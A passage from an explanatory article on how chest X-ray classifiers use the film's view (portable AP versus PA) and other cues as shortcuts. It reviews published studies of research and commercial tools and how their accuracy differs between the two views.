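The pneumonia examples were worse. The classifier gave one film a 5% probability of pneumonia, compared with an average rate of 1.2%, which put the film in the top 2.5% of the collection. Most of the increase came from the lower edges of the image, and two of the most suspicious areas in the right lung lowered the score. On another film, the word PORTABLE and the side markers raised the score, while the abnormal part of the lung strongly lowered it. Zech suspected that classifiers rely on such cues more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart because pneumonia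 is harder to see.

These are a few chosen films, and Zech presented them as suggestive. The collection does not record which films are portable, so he could not test how often the scores tracked the type of machine. Each square also reflects some of the surrounding image, because the network combines neighbouring areas.

A larger problem is that a heatmap can look good even when a classifier relies on the view or the hospital. Janizek and colleagues made heatmaps for their network that recognised the view. The side marker and the printed text mattered, but so did pixels all over the film, including those inside the lungs. Zech and colleagues had found that information identifying the hospital was similarly widespread. When they divided films from the National Institutes of Health into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

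If a pneumonia classifier's heatmap highlights the lungs, the classifier may be responding to pneumonia or to the way lungs look on an AP film. Janizek and colleagues concluded that heatmaps can raise suspicion of a shortcut but can hardly rule one out. Because the view affects how the lungs themselves look, covering the word PORTABLE would remove an obvious cue but leave most of the others.

### Predicting the view from the score alone

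Janizek and colleagues tested the classifier's score, rather than the image or the features, for information about the view. They trained a pneumonia classifier on CheXpert in the usual way, then trained a much smaller network to predict the view from only the pneumonia score, a single number for each film. If the score were unrelated to the view, this second network could do no better than chance.

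The test identified the view much better than chance, but it did no better than chance when repeated with the patient's sex. Sex is a good control because it can be recognised almost perfectly from the pixels, while the pneumonia label was about equally common in men (2.39%) and women (2.42%). Recognising sex would therefore not have helped the classifier predict the label, and its pneumonia score did not reflect sex. The view was just as easy to recognise, and it did help to predict the label.

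The result for sex fits Kim and colleagues' later finding that removing sex from a model's features hardly affects its accuracy. The result for the view is harder to interpret because the pneumonia label was more common in one view than in the other. Even a classifier that detects only pneumonia will, on average, give higher scores to the view where pneumonia is more common.

### Same disease status, different view

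Suppose that 40% of AP films and 10% of PA films show a disease, and that a perfect detector gives every diseased film a score of 1 and every healthy film a score of 0. In a random pair of one AP film and one PA film, the AP film scores higher 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), the PA film scores higher 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1), and the two tie the remaining 58% of the time. Counting ties as half, the score predicts the view with an AUC of 0.65, even though the detector does not use the view.

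There are thus two different ways for a score to be independent of the view. Let S be the score, V the view and D the disease status, with 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. Marginal independence means that the scores have the same distribution on AP films as on PA films:

P(S ≤ s | V = AP) = P(S ≤ s | V = PA) for every s.

Conditional independence means that they have the same distribution among patients with the same disease status:

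P(S ≤ s | D = d, V = AP) = P(S ≤ s | D = d, V = PA) for every s, with d = 0 and with d = 1.

When disease rates differ between the views, a perfect detector meets the conditional requirement but fails the marginal one, and no useful score can meet both. Under the conditional requirement, diseased films have the same score distribution in both views, and so do healthy films. Each view's scores are a mixture of these two distributions, but in different proportions. The marginal requirement is that the mixtures match, which is possible only if the two distributions are identical, and then the score carries no information about the disease.

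Forcing marginal independence on the perfect detector would make it misclassify many films. If it had to flag 25 of every 100 films in each view, it would miss at least 15 of the 40 diseased ones among 100 AP films. Among 100 PA films, only 10 of which are diseased, it would flag at least 15 healthy ones.

The sharper test of a shortcut is therefore the conditional one. Janizek and colleagues checked marginal independence, which is also the condition that their adversarial training method was designed to enforce. Still, their figures say something about conditional independence, because that condition limits how well a score can predict the view. If p(AP) and p(PA) are the disease rates in the two views and A is the classifier's AUC for the disease, then under conditional independence

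AUC for the view = 0.5 + (p(AP) − p(PA)) × (A − 0.5).

When disease is more common on PA films, the two rates swap places. Since A cannot exceed 1, the AUC for the view cannot exceed 0.5 plus half the difference in disease rates. This limit holds even if a second network transforms the score in a complicated way before predicting the view.

The ceiling is 0.51 for the pneumonia rates in CheXpert. Janizek and colleagues also repeated their test on the four classifiers they had trained with increasingly unequal pneumonia rates. The ceilings below assume that the test films had the same rates as the training films.

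| Pneumonia on PA films | Pneumonia on AP films | AUC for the view, from the score | Ceiling under conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The last three AUCs are far above their ceilings, so the difference in pneumonia rates cannot account for them. The scores must have differed between AP and PA films with the same pneumonia label. The second row matters most in practice, because its two-to-one ratio is close to CheXpert's overall ratio.

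The pneumonia score predicted the view only when the view helped to predict the label during training. Another condition that is more common in one view could also make the score predict the view, but for a single finding to produce an AUC of 0.94, its frequency would have to differ between the views by nearly 90 percentage points. An AUC of 0.76 would require a difference of about 50 points, which is conceivable for tubes and other devices. However, the classifier in the first row was trained on the same hospital's films, where sicker patients presumably still had more AP films and more tubes, and its score did not predict the view at all. Each figure seems to come from a single classifier, without a margin of error, but the differences are large.

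Pereira and colleagues checked part of the conditional requirement, the case of diseased films (d = 1), by comparing sensitivity between the views at one threshold for each finding. Sensitivity was generally higher in the view where the finding was more common, which was AP for edema and PA for hernia. A classifier would produce this pattern if it added to its score for films in that view, or if the disease were easier for it to detect there. False alarms on healthy films would help distinguish these explanations, since adding to the score also raises false alarms, but the researchers did not report them by view.

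Zech and colleagues' results allow a fuller check of whether a classifier's score depends on the hospital. If the score is independent of the hospital given disease status, it separates diseased from healthy films equally well whether they come from the same hospital or different ones, so the pooled AUC equals the AUC within each hospital. A pneumonia classifier trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films, 0.733 on the NIH's and 0.931 on the two together. Ranking the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH.

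The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates, as Janizek and colleagues later did for the view. When 5% of the films from each hospital showed pneumonia, the pooled AUC was 0.739, about the same as the 0.732 on films from a third hospital system in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the AUC on the Indiana films fell to 0.641. The classifier had evidently learned to score films by where they came from. Nobody has reported the same analysis for the two departments at Mount Sinai, where the difference in rates was much smaller.

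*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) provides the most direct conditional evidence about the view. The study kept a general-purpose image network unchanged and trained a new final stage on ChestX-ray14. This stage builds each disease score from the contributions of a few scales, called axes. The training data did not include view labels, but one axis separated PA from AP films with an AUC of 0.86.

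They then compared films that followed the usual association between view and finding with films that went against it. For a finding that is more common on AP films, the first group contains diseased AP films and healthy PA films, and the second contains diseased PA films and healthy AP films. Under conditional independence, the AUC would be the same in both groups, but it was 0.88 in the first and 0.66 in the second. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, this gap corresponds to a shift between views about half as large as the difference between the average scores of diseased and healthy films.

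Huang and colleagues found another axis that varied with the rotation of the film, but their tests indicated that the classifier did not rely on it. The axis for the view was less specific to the view than its AUC suggests. Among PA films alone, where the view cannot vary, it varied with hyperinflation (lungs that hold too much air). That part of the score therefore reflected both the view and a sign of lung disease.

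Even a conditional test holds only the label constant, and patients with the same label can differ greatly in how ill they are. An AP film labelled with consolidation may show fluid throughout both lungs, while a PA film with the same label shows one small patch, and a good detector might well score the first film higher. An AP film without the label often shows another disease that looks similar. Both effects would widen the gap between 0.88 and 0.66 even if the classifier didn't use the view. They are less of a problem for Janizek and colleagues' comparison of four classifiers, which were all trained on films from one hospital and differed mainly in how strongly the view was associated with the pneumonia label.

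## How accurate are research classifiers within each view?

On ChestX-ray14, a standard network detected 90% of the AP films labelled with edema but only 52% of the PA films with that label. Published AUCs for the same collection differ much less between the views, and are about 0.02 to 0.05 higher for PA films. The same classifier can produce both results because sensitivity, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold.

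### Sensitivity at a single threshold

The edema figures come from Pereira and colleagues, who used DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research. They divided ChestX-ray14 into five parts, keeping each patient's films together, and trained the network five times, each time testing it on the part left out. For each finding, they chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity and used it for both AP and PA films.

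| Finding | PA share of films with the finding | Sensitivity on AP films | Sensitivity on PA films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 12% | 90% | 52% |
| Consolidation | 33% | 88% | 53% |
| Pneumonia | 44% | 79% | 55% |
| Infiltration | 47% | 82% | 43% |
| Pleural effusion | 49% | 84% | 83% |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 82% | 74% |
| Enlarged heart | 56% | 82% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 60% | 85% | 83% |
| Mass | 62% | 72% | 80% |
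| Pneumothorax | 64% | 71% | 83% |
| Nodule | 66% | 66% | 69% |
| Pleural thickening | 71% | 66% | 80% |
| Fibrosis | 84% | 45% | 77% |
| Hernia | 85% | 55% | 82% |

Average sensitivity over the fourteen findings was 75% on AP films and 72% on PA films. These averages are close because sensitivity was higher on AP films for some findings and on PA films for others. For a single finding, the average gap was 18 percentage points. Some of the figures are based on very few films. Each of the five test parts had only about seven AP films with a hernia, and sensitivity on them had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across the parts.

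Pereira and colleagues concluded that the classifier does worse, for each finding, in the view where that finding is rarer. Thirteen of the fourteen findings fit this pattern. The exception is emphysema (damaged, overinflated lung). Most of its films are PA, but sensitivity was three points higher on AP films, a difference smaller than the variation between the five parts. Infiltration is a more serious problem for the claim. It has the largest gap, at 39 points, while effusion has a gap of one or two, even though films with infiltration are split almost as evenly between the views as those with effusion.

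The view helps to predict a finding only if the PA share among films with that finding differs from 60%, the PA share of the whole collection, rather than from 50%. By this standard, emphysema is unrelated to the view and should have no gap in sensitivity, while infiltration is clearly more common on AP films. The enlarged heart becomes the exception, since it is slightly more common on AP films but sensitivity was eight points higher on PA films. This may be because the width of the heart's shadow is a less reliable sign on an AP film.

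The odds ratios for infiltration and effusion are close (1.9 and 1.6), so they do not fully explain the difference between the two. The classifier is also worse at detecting infiltration, with a pooled AUC of 0.72, the lowest of the fourteen, compared with 0.89 for effusion. The earlier formula for the best shift implies that a classifier can gain more from the view when it detects the disease poorly.

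A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the scores of diseased films are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each view, sensitivities of 90% on AP films and 52% on PA films mean that the average score for films with edema was 1.2 higher on AP. The formula, which uses the pooled AUC to estimate the distance between diseased and healthy films, gives a best shift of 1.3. The two figures are 1.1 and 0.9 for consolidation, 1.1 and 0.8 for infiltration, and 0.7 and 0.6 for pneumonia. For fibrosis, both figures are 0.9, but PA films score higher. Across all fourteen findings, the correlation between the two sets of figures is about 0.95.

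A classifier would produce this match if it learned to adjust its scores for the view by about the amount that best fits the training data. A classifier that ignores the view might also produce it, if patients in the view where a finding is more common tend to have more obvious disease.

A shortage of training films is a weaker explanation, although Pereira and colleagues suggest it when they write that models do better on the view most common in their training data. In ChestX-ray14, the classifier found 43% of the roughly 9,400 PA films labelled with infiltration, but 83% of the roughly 1,500 labelled with emphysema.

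Pereira and colleagues don't break down AUC or their results for healthy films by view. The 38-point gap for edema may therefore come from using a single threshold for both views rather than from poorer recognition of edema on PA films.

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) presents a method for ranking the films in each class by how hard they are for a classifier, and applies it to a collection in which just over a third of the films are AP. For effusion, AP films tended to be hard when the patient was healthy and easy when the patient had an effusion. This is the pattern to expect if the classifier scores AP films higher whether or not they show disease. A second finding had a similar pattern, but for a third, AP films were hard among diseased patients. The rankings do not give error rates, so they cannot show how large the effect is.

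### AUC within AP and PA films

AUCs calculated separately for each view are a better guide to how well a classifier recognises disease, because a uniform shift in the scores of AP films does not affect them. *CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025) reports these AUCs for a vision transformer trained and tested on the official split of ChestX-ray14. A vision transformer is a newer kind of network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The average AUC for the fourteen findings was 0.786 on 14,499 AP films and 0.803 on 11,096 PA films. With larger input images, it was 0.803 on AP films and 0.822 on PA films.

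The difference of just under 0.02 is small given that the official split puts AP films at a disadvantage, since they make up 57% of the test films but only about 35% of those available for training (by subtraction from the collection's total). Statheros and colleagues call their results by view descriptive because they did not design the test to detect differences between groups. Large differences could also cancel out in the averages, as they do in the average sensitivities in Pereira and colleagues' results.

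The pooled AUC was 0.808, higher than in either view alone, so comparisons between films from different views must have raised it. They added roughly the difference between the pooled AUC and the midpoint of the two within-view AUCs, which is a little over 0.01. The increase is small because it is averaged over fourteen findings, many only weakly associated with the view. It could be considerably larger for edema.

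A classifier trained on films from a single view can't use the view to predict disease, because it is the same for every film. *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018) is an early example of this approach, with separate networks for AP, PA and side-view films. The average AUC over thirteen diseases and a "no finding" label was 0.655 for the AP network, 0.702 for the PA network and 0.706 for the side-view network. The side-view network had the highest AUC for edema, effusion and pneumonia, while the PA network was best for an enlarged heart, atelectasis, fibrosis, infiltrates and pleural thickening.

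In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained separate AP and PA classifiers for pleural effusion in three collections. They needed classifiers that could not rely on the association between view and disease, because they planned to use them to judge artificially altered films. On new films from ChestX-ray14, the AUC was 0.812 for the AP classifier and 0.863 for the PA classifier.

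A classifier with similar sensitivity on both views can still raise more false alarms on one of them. Pereira and colleagues' classifier found 84% of effusions on AP films and 83% on PA films. If it had the same AUCs as Xing and colleagues' classifiers, and its scores were normally distributed with equal variance, its specificity would be about 60% on AP films and 73% on PA films. False alarms would then be much more common among bedside patients. This calculation is only an illustration, because the sensitivities and AUCs come from different networks.

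The other two collections gave less consistent results. In CheXpert, the AP classifier was ahead on the test films, by 0.928 to 0.911, but behind on the films that Xing and colleagues set aside to choose between versions of the network, by 0.919 to 0.935. Both differences are small and probably noise.

In BRAX, a Brazilian collection, the AP classifier reached 0.663, compared with 0.853 for PA films. The BRAX test set has 3,000 films, of which about 30% are AP and 5% show an effusion. If effusion is equally common in both views, only about 50 AP films show one. This gives the AP figure a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, which is too small to explain the 0.19 gap between the views.

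In all three collections, the classifier for the more common view had the higher AUC on the test films. PA films are the majority in ChestX-ray14 and BRAX, and AP films make up more than 80% of CheXpert. Training a separate classifier for each view prevents it from using the view as a proxy for severity, but it also means that each classifier learns from a different number of films. The AP classifiers in ChestX-ray14 and BRAX may have done worse because AP films are harder to read, or because these classifiers had fewer films to learn from. A fairer comparison would train both classifiers on the same numbers of diseased and healthy films.

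### One classifier, two groups of patients in Munich

In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested a public, ChestX-ray14-trained version of CheXNet at a hospital in Munich. One group contained 563 upright PA films from the emergency department, and another contained 166 supine AP films, mostly of critically ill patients who also had a CT scan within 90 minutes.

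The AUC for effusion was 0.897 on the PA films and 0.762 on the AP films, a much larger drop than in the studies that stayed within one collection. But the groups differed in more than the view. Three experienced radiologists, working only from the films, decided by majority whether disease was present in the PA group, while CT was the reference for the AP group. CT shows fluid that is invisible on a supine film, so the classifier was marked wrong in some cases that a panel of radiologists would also have missed. The comparison patients differed as well. The emergency PA films included many with no abnormality, whereas the supine AP films came from patients with shadows at the base of the lungs, and the task was to work out the cause.

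Doctors' results differed even more between the two groups. For effusion, the combined ratings of three trainee radiologists had an AUC of 0.965 on the PA films, while a fully qualified radiologist reached 0.710 on the AP films, below the classifier's 0.762. Different doctors read each group, and those who read the supine AP films used a coarser rating scale, which can lower the AUC. Still, the results suggest that much of the classifier's drop occurred because the task was harder on the AP films.

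For pneumonia, Rudolph and colleagues compared three of the classifier's outputs with the same reference diagnosis. The AUC of the "consolidation" output fell from 0.873 on PA films to 0.673 on AP films, and that of the "pneumonia" output fell from 0.876 to 0.801. The AUC of the "infiltration" output rose from 0.737 to 0.825, although the study's abstract reports this result backwards. They suggest that the infiltration label in ChestX-ray14 often accompanies collapsed lung and fluid, so the classifier may have learned a broader category than pneumonia. On the supine AP films, the choice of output changed the AUC by as much as 0.15, more than the pneumonia output's AUC changed between views.

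The table brings the results by view together. All figures are AUCs except those from Pereira and colleagues.

| Study and design | Finding | AP films | PA films | Held fixed between the views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues: one network, ChestX-ray14 | Average of 14 findings (sensitivity) | 75% | 72% | Network, training, threshold |
| Statheros and colleagues: one network, ChestX-ray14 | Average of 14 findings | 0.786 | 0.803 | Network, training |
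| *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays*: one network per view | Average of 13 diseases and "no finding" | 0.655 | 0.702 | Training method |
| Xing and colleagues: one network per view, ChestX-ray14 | Effusion | 0.812 | 0.863 | Source of films, network design |
| Same design, CheXpert | Effusion | 0.928 | 0.911 | Source of films, network design |
| Same design, BRAX | Effusion | 0.663 | 0.853 | Source of films, network design |
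| Rudolph and colleagues: one network, tested in Munich | Effusion | 0.762 | 0.897 | Network only |
| Same test | Pneumonia, "consolidation" output | 0.673 | 0.873 | Network only |
| Same test | Pneumonia, "pneumonia" output | 0.801 | 0.876 | Network only |
| Same test | Pneumonia, "infiltration" output | 0.825 | 0.737 | Network only |

### What a single view leaves in

A classifier tested on a single view can't use the view as a clue, but it can still use other clues. Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on supine AP films from 1,476 patients with a pneumothorax and 4,782 without one. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.82, depending on the size of the pneumothorax. Chest drains were visible on 73% of the films with a pneumothorax and 13% of the others. By the formula used earlier for the view, classifying the films only by whether a drain was present would give an AUC of 0.80.

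When the researchers compared pneumothorax films that had no drain with healthy films that had one, the classifier's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.59. In the opposite comparison, where only the pneumothorax films had drains, it rose to between 0.80 and 0.88. A classifier can therefore get a respectable AUC on AP films alone even when it can barely detect an untreated pneumothorax.

PA films also come from very different patients. *The Subgroup Imperative* (Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined how well classifiers carry over to different patient groups, care settings and diseases at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The test set, which has its own record as *Trillium Health Partners Adult Posteroanterior Chest Radiograph External Test Set (2016–2020)*, contains only adult PA films, so any difference in performance between care settings cannot be a difference between bedside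 and upright films. It must have another cause, such as how ill the patients were, what devices they had, or how their doctors worded the reports from which a program took the labels.

Members of the same group had earlier found large drops in accuracy at this hospital system in a smaller test. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) reports results for four classifiers on 410 films, some of which the researchers chose because they were difficult or unusual. Sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points lower than the developers had reported, and specificity was 10.5 points lower. One classifier was an outside developer's tool that the hospital was considering using to sort films of inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients by urgency. It accepts only PA films, so its accuracy figures do not apply to inpatients who cannot stand.

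## How do commercial tools perform on portable films?

In a 2026 test in Ankara, two commercial tools raised roughly three times as many false alarms for lung shadowing on portable AP films as on PA films. One also missed more than half of the pleural effusions that radiologists could see on the portable films. Few evaluations of marketed products report results by view in this much detail, and some pool the two views or leave out portable films.

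### Two tools checked against CT

Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, compared two commercial tools on 1,707 films (1,378 PA and 329 portable AP) of 1,680 adults at a university hospital. The article does not name the vendors, so a hospital cannot check whether it owns one of the tools. According to the manufacturers, vendor A trained its tool on more than 300,000 films and vendor B on about 4 million. Both tools ran at their manufacturers' thresholds.

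Each film had a matching chest CT scan. A thoracic radiologist and at least one trainee looked for seven abnormalities on the scan, then decided whether each was also visible on the film. Only the visible ones counted towards sensitivity. The researchers excluded the rest rather than counting them as healthy findings. Because the two tools label lung shadows differently, the researchers grouped collapsed lung, edema, consolidation and other opacities into one category, airspace disease.

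| | Vendor A, PA | Vendor A, portable AP | Vendor B, PA | Vendor B, portable AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease: specificity | 94.8% | 82.1% | 94.4% | 86.1% |
| Effusion: sensitivity | 85.6% | 82.6% | 72.3% | 44.7% |
| Effusion: share of all cases correct | 86.8% | 78.0% | 89.6% | 66.8% |
| Effusion: specificity (calculated) | 87% | 73% | 94% | 91% |

The last row can be calculated from the other figures. The sensitivities and overall counts are consistent with 190 visible effusions on portable films and 292 on PA films. The share of correct cases then gives the specificity.

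Vendor A's tool had about 14 points lower specificity for effusion on portable films than on PA films, so it looks less robust than its sensitivity alone suggests. Its sensitivity was only three points lower, a difference that could be chance, and Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues describe it as preserved. Vendor B's tool wrongly flagged few portable films without an effusion, but it missed 105 of the 190 visible effusions. It was correct more often than vendor A's tool on PA films and less often on portable films. A hospital that chose between them on PA results alone could pick the less accurate one for its intensive care unit.

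For effusion, both tools had lower sensitivity and lower specificity on portable films, whereas a uniform shift in scores would have raised one and lowered the other. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, these figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.94 for each tool on PA films, and of 0.86 for vendor A and 0.80 for vendor B on portable films. These gaps are larger than the 0.02 to 0.05 that researchers found within ChestX-ray14.

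### What the CT requirement does to the figures

The study includes only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT scan, often because the case was serious or the film left a question open. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues point out that these patients have more disease than a hospital's usual patients, which raises the share of alarms that are correct. This selection probably also lowers specificity, because a tool can mistake one abnormality for another. The effect on the portable films is harder to predict, because patients had to be taken to the scanner, so the sample presumably lacks many of the bedside patients who were too unstable to move.

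Excluding abnormalities that only CT showed raises sensitivity, especially on portable films. Of the 192 effusions that only CT showed, 46% were in patients with portable films, though only 19% of the films were portable. If the tools flagged none of these effusions, vendor A's sensitivity for all effusions on CT was 63% on PA films and 56% on portable films, and vendor B's was 53% and 30%. Most of the effusions that only CT showed were small, so missing them may often have done little harm.

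Hindsight, by contrast, can lower measured sensitivity. A radiologist who has just seen an effusion on CT may notice a faint sign of it on the film that nobody would spot in routine reading. Counting such cases as visible makes the test harder for the tools, so Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues regard their sensitivities as conservative. They expect no such effect on specificity, because CT alone determined which findings were absent.

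### False alarms on a ward

A specificity of 82.1% means 17.9 false alarms for every 100 disease-free cases. If each film is one case, the Ankara figures give the following numbers for films without airspace disease.

| False alarms per 100 films without airspace disease | PA films | Portable AP films |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 5.2 | 17.9 |
| Vendor B | 5.6 | 13.9 |

On a ward where radiographers take ten such portable films a day, vendor A's tool would raise nearly two false alarms a day. At its false-alarm rate on PA films, it would raise about one every two days. A doctor has to check each alarm and may order a CT scan, which means moving a patient who had a portable film because moving them was difficult or risky. Doctors may also start to ignore the alarms if most are false.

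The real number per film could be higher or lower, because the researchers counted findings and one film could contribute several. The 1,707 films produced 3,838 cases without airspace disease. With each patient counted once and both views pooled, specificity was 89.3% for vendor A and 93.7% for vendor B. Counting findings gave about 93% for both. If the two ways of counting differ by the same ratio on portable films, vendor A's tool would wrongly flag about 26 of every 100 patients without airspace disease, and vendor B's about 13.

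The patients without airspace disease were still ill enough to need a CT scan, and many had an effusion or another abnormality. Someone who has a portable film only because of a broken hip probably has a lower risk of a false alarm.

### Four products in Danish hospitals

Louis Plesner and colleagues tested four commercial tools on films of 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals, rather than on patients selected by CT (RSNA, *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray*, 2023). The tools were Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgences, Oxipit's ChestEye and Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion (Diagnostic Imaging, *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings*). Thoracic radiologists with access to each patient's earlier and later images decided what each film showed.

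Specificity for airspace disease and pneumothorax was lower on AP films than on PA films. For effusion, two of the tools had clearly lower specificity on AP films, a third showed no significant difference at either of its two thresholds, and the fourth does not assess AP films for effusion. RSNA reports the direction of these differences and the number of films in each group, while the percentages by view are in a supplementary table of the paper.

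The group sizes imply how common each finding was.

| Finding | AP films with the finding | PA films with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 158 of 476 (33%) | 235 of 1,564 (15%) |
| Pleural effusion | 136 of 476 (29%) | 229 of 1,564 (15%) |
| Pneumothorax | 10 of 476 (2%) | 68 of 1,564 (4%) |

Because the patients were consecutive and radiologists labelled the films, these rates are a better guide to ordinary hospital work than those in the public training collections. They also show why staff might not notice a loss of specificity. Suppose vendor A's tool from Ankara found 63% of visible airspace disease in both views, which was its overall sensitivity there. At the Danish disease rates, 64% of its alarms on AP films and 68% on PA films would be correct. A radiologist who saw only the alarms would think the tool almost equally reliable in both views, even though patients without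 airspace disease would be more than three times as likely to get a false alarm on an AP film as on a PA film.

Across both views, the tools wrongly flagged airspace disease on 13.7% to 36.9% of the films without it, compared with 11.6% for the original radiology reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because they also had the patient's history, earlier images and any side view.

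The tools' specificity for airspace disease fell as the number of other findings on a film rose, from 85% to 96% on films with at most one finding to 27% to 69% on films with four or more. Bedside patients often have several problems at once, which probably explains some of the difference between the views. One of the paper's examples is an AP film of a 78-year-old man who had just had a central venous catheter placed. All four tools mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax, an error absent from the radiology report.

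### Pneumothorax in patients who are not upright

The Danish AP films included only ten pneumothoraces, and the Ankara films included only 20 visible ones across both views, too few to compare sensitivity by view. Two studies of Annalise CXR version 1.2, an earlier version of one of the products tested on the Danish films, had more cases, but both examined posture rather than beam direction.

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial tool on 2,557 examinations. Of all the examinations they collected, 57% came from a private radiology practice in Australia and the rest from MIMIC-CXR in Boston. In 595 examinations, the patient was lying down or half sitting. They expected the tool to do about as well in this group as in the whole set, and treated an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically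 important.

For an ordinary pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 in the whole set and 0.968 in patients who were not upright. For a tension pneumothorax, which the study defined as one that pushes the centre of the chest towards the other side, the AUCs were 0.997 and 0.995. Both differences were well within the margin, so the results supported the hypothesis, although the AUC fell more for patients who were not upright than for any other subgroup. The tool also did well on examinations without a chest drain (AUC 0.986), unlike the pneumothorax classifiers that relied on drains.

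The real effect of posture is probably larger than 0.013, because the whole set includes the patients who were not upright, and the article gives no separate AUC for the upright ones. The radiologists who set the reference diagnosis may also have missed faint pneumothoraces on supine films, and Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide part of the drop. The upright group had an advantage besides posture, since the researchers counted every examination with a side view as upright and used the side views too. The article reports only AUCs, with no sensitivities by posture. The test films came from the same population as the training films, and most of the research team worked for the tool's maker, which funded the study.

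The second study reports how many pneumothoraces the tool missed, but only in supine patients. Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, tested the tool on 1,400 supine AP films of trauma patients in Melbourne, all of whom had a CT scan within 24 hours. The tool found 67 of 171 pneumothoraces, a sensitivity of 39.2%, and gave two false positives among the 1,229 patients without one. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 33.1% and a specificity of 99.4%.

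Unlike the Ankara team, Gipson and colleagues counted every pneumothorax on CT, including any that nobody could have seen on the film. This explains much of the low sensitivity, and the radiologists' similar result supports that explanation. With an AUC of 0.926, the tool's scores separated the two groups far better than a sensitivity of 39.2% suggests, so a lower threshold would have found more pneumothoraces but raised more false alarms. Almost all the films came from a fixed machine in the trauma centre, so the study is evidence about supine AP films and only indirectly about portable ones.

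In the Munich study, Rudolph and colleagues compared doctors with a research model rather than a commercial product. On the supine films, the model's best AUC for pneumonia was 0.825, compared with 0.782 for the combined judgment of two radiology readers, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Evaluations and clearances without results by view

Other recent evaluations do not settle how commercial tools perform on portable films. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR, made by HeviAI, on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They included both AP and PA films but reported results by finding and by hospital, not by view. The tool produced 15 false alarms for consolidation or opacity per 100 examinations, and its specificity for this finding ranged from 73% to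 92% between hospitals. Basar and colleagues mention the mix of AP and PA films as one possible reason for this range, but nobody can tell how much it explains without results by view.

Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same product on 920 emergency patients and excluded portable AP films. The product detected 90.8% of CT-confirmed pneumothoraces, compared with 50.8% for an emergency physician who saw only the films. The difference from the 39.2% in Melbourne cannot be attributed to posture alone, because the products and patients also differed. But a hospital could not assume that the product would reach 90.8% on portable films.

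Regulators' documents can show whether a maker intends its tool for AP films. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the intended use of each medical software product it clears for sale. EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax is intended for PA films of adults, according to Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System*, a summary of its clearance file. Its sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98% therefore don't show how well it performs on portable AP films.

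Other products are cleared for both views. SmartChest flags suspected effusions and pneumothoraces so that radiologists can read those films sooner. Its FDA form covers PA and AP films, as does the form for qXR-PTX-PE, a similar product. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 94.9% for effusion on 1,070 films, with consistent results across age and gender.

Those checks do not rule out a large difference between the views. If a fifth of the films without an effusion were AP, a pooled specificity of 94.9% could come from 94.9% in both views, or from 98% on PA films and 82.5% on AP films. These figures by view are not estimates for qXR-PTX-PE. A buyer would need the results by view to tell the two cases apart.

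## Is lower accuracy on portable films due to a shortcut, the image or the patient?

A classifier may do worse on portable films because it relies on a shortcut, because the images are poorer, or because the patients are harder to diagnose. No published study appears to separate these causes fully for chest films. The evidence suggests that a shortcut explains many of the errors classifiers make at a single threshold, while poorer images and harder patients explain most of the lower AUC on AP films.

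### What each explanation predicts

If a shortcut is the cause and the disease is more common on AP films, the classifier will wrongly flag healthy AP films and miss disease on PA films. Both errors should become less common if researchers train the same classifier on films in which view and disease are unrelated.

Raising the scores of all AP films equally would not change the AUC within them, but raising some more than others could lower it. The classifier might respond to how much a film looks like a bedside film, which varies among AP films for reasons that may have nothing to do with the disease. If the AUC would otherwise be 0.85, and the standard deviation of the increase is half that of the scores within each group (films with the disease and films without it), the AUC falls to 0.82.

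If poorer images are the cause, both classifiers and doctors should miss more disease and raise more false alarms on AP films. The same patient should also be harder to diagnose on an AP film than on a PA film taken a few minutes later.

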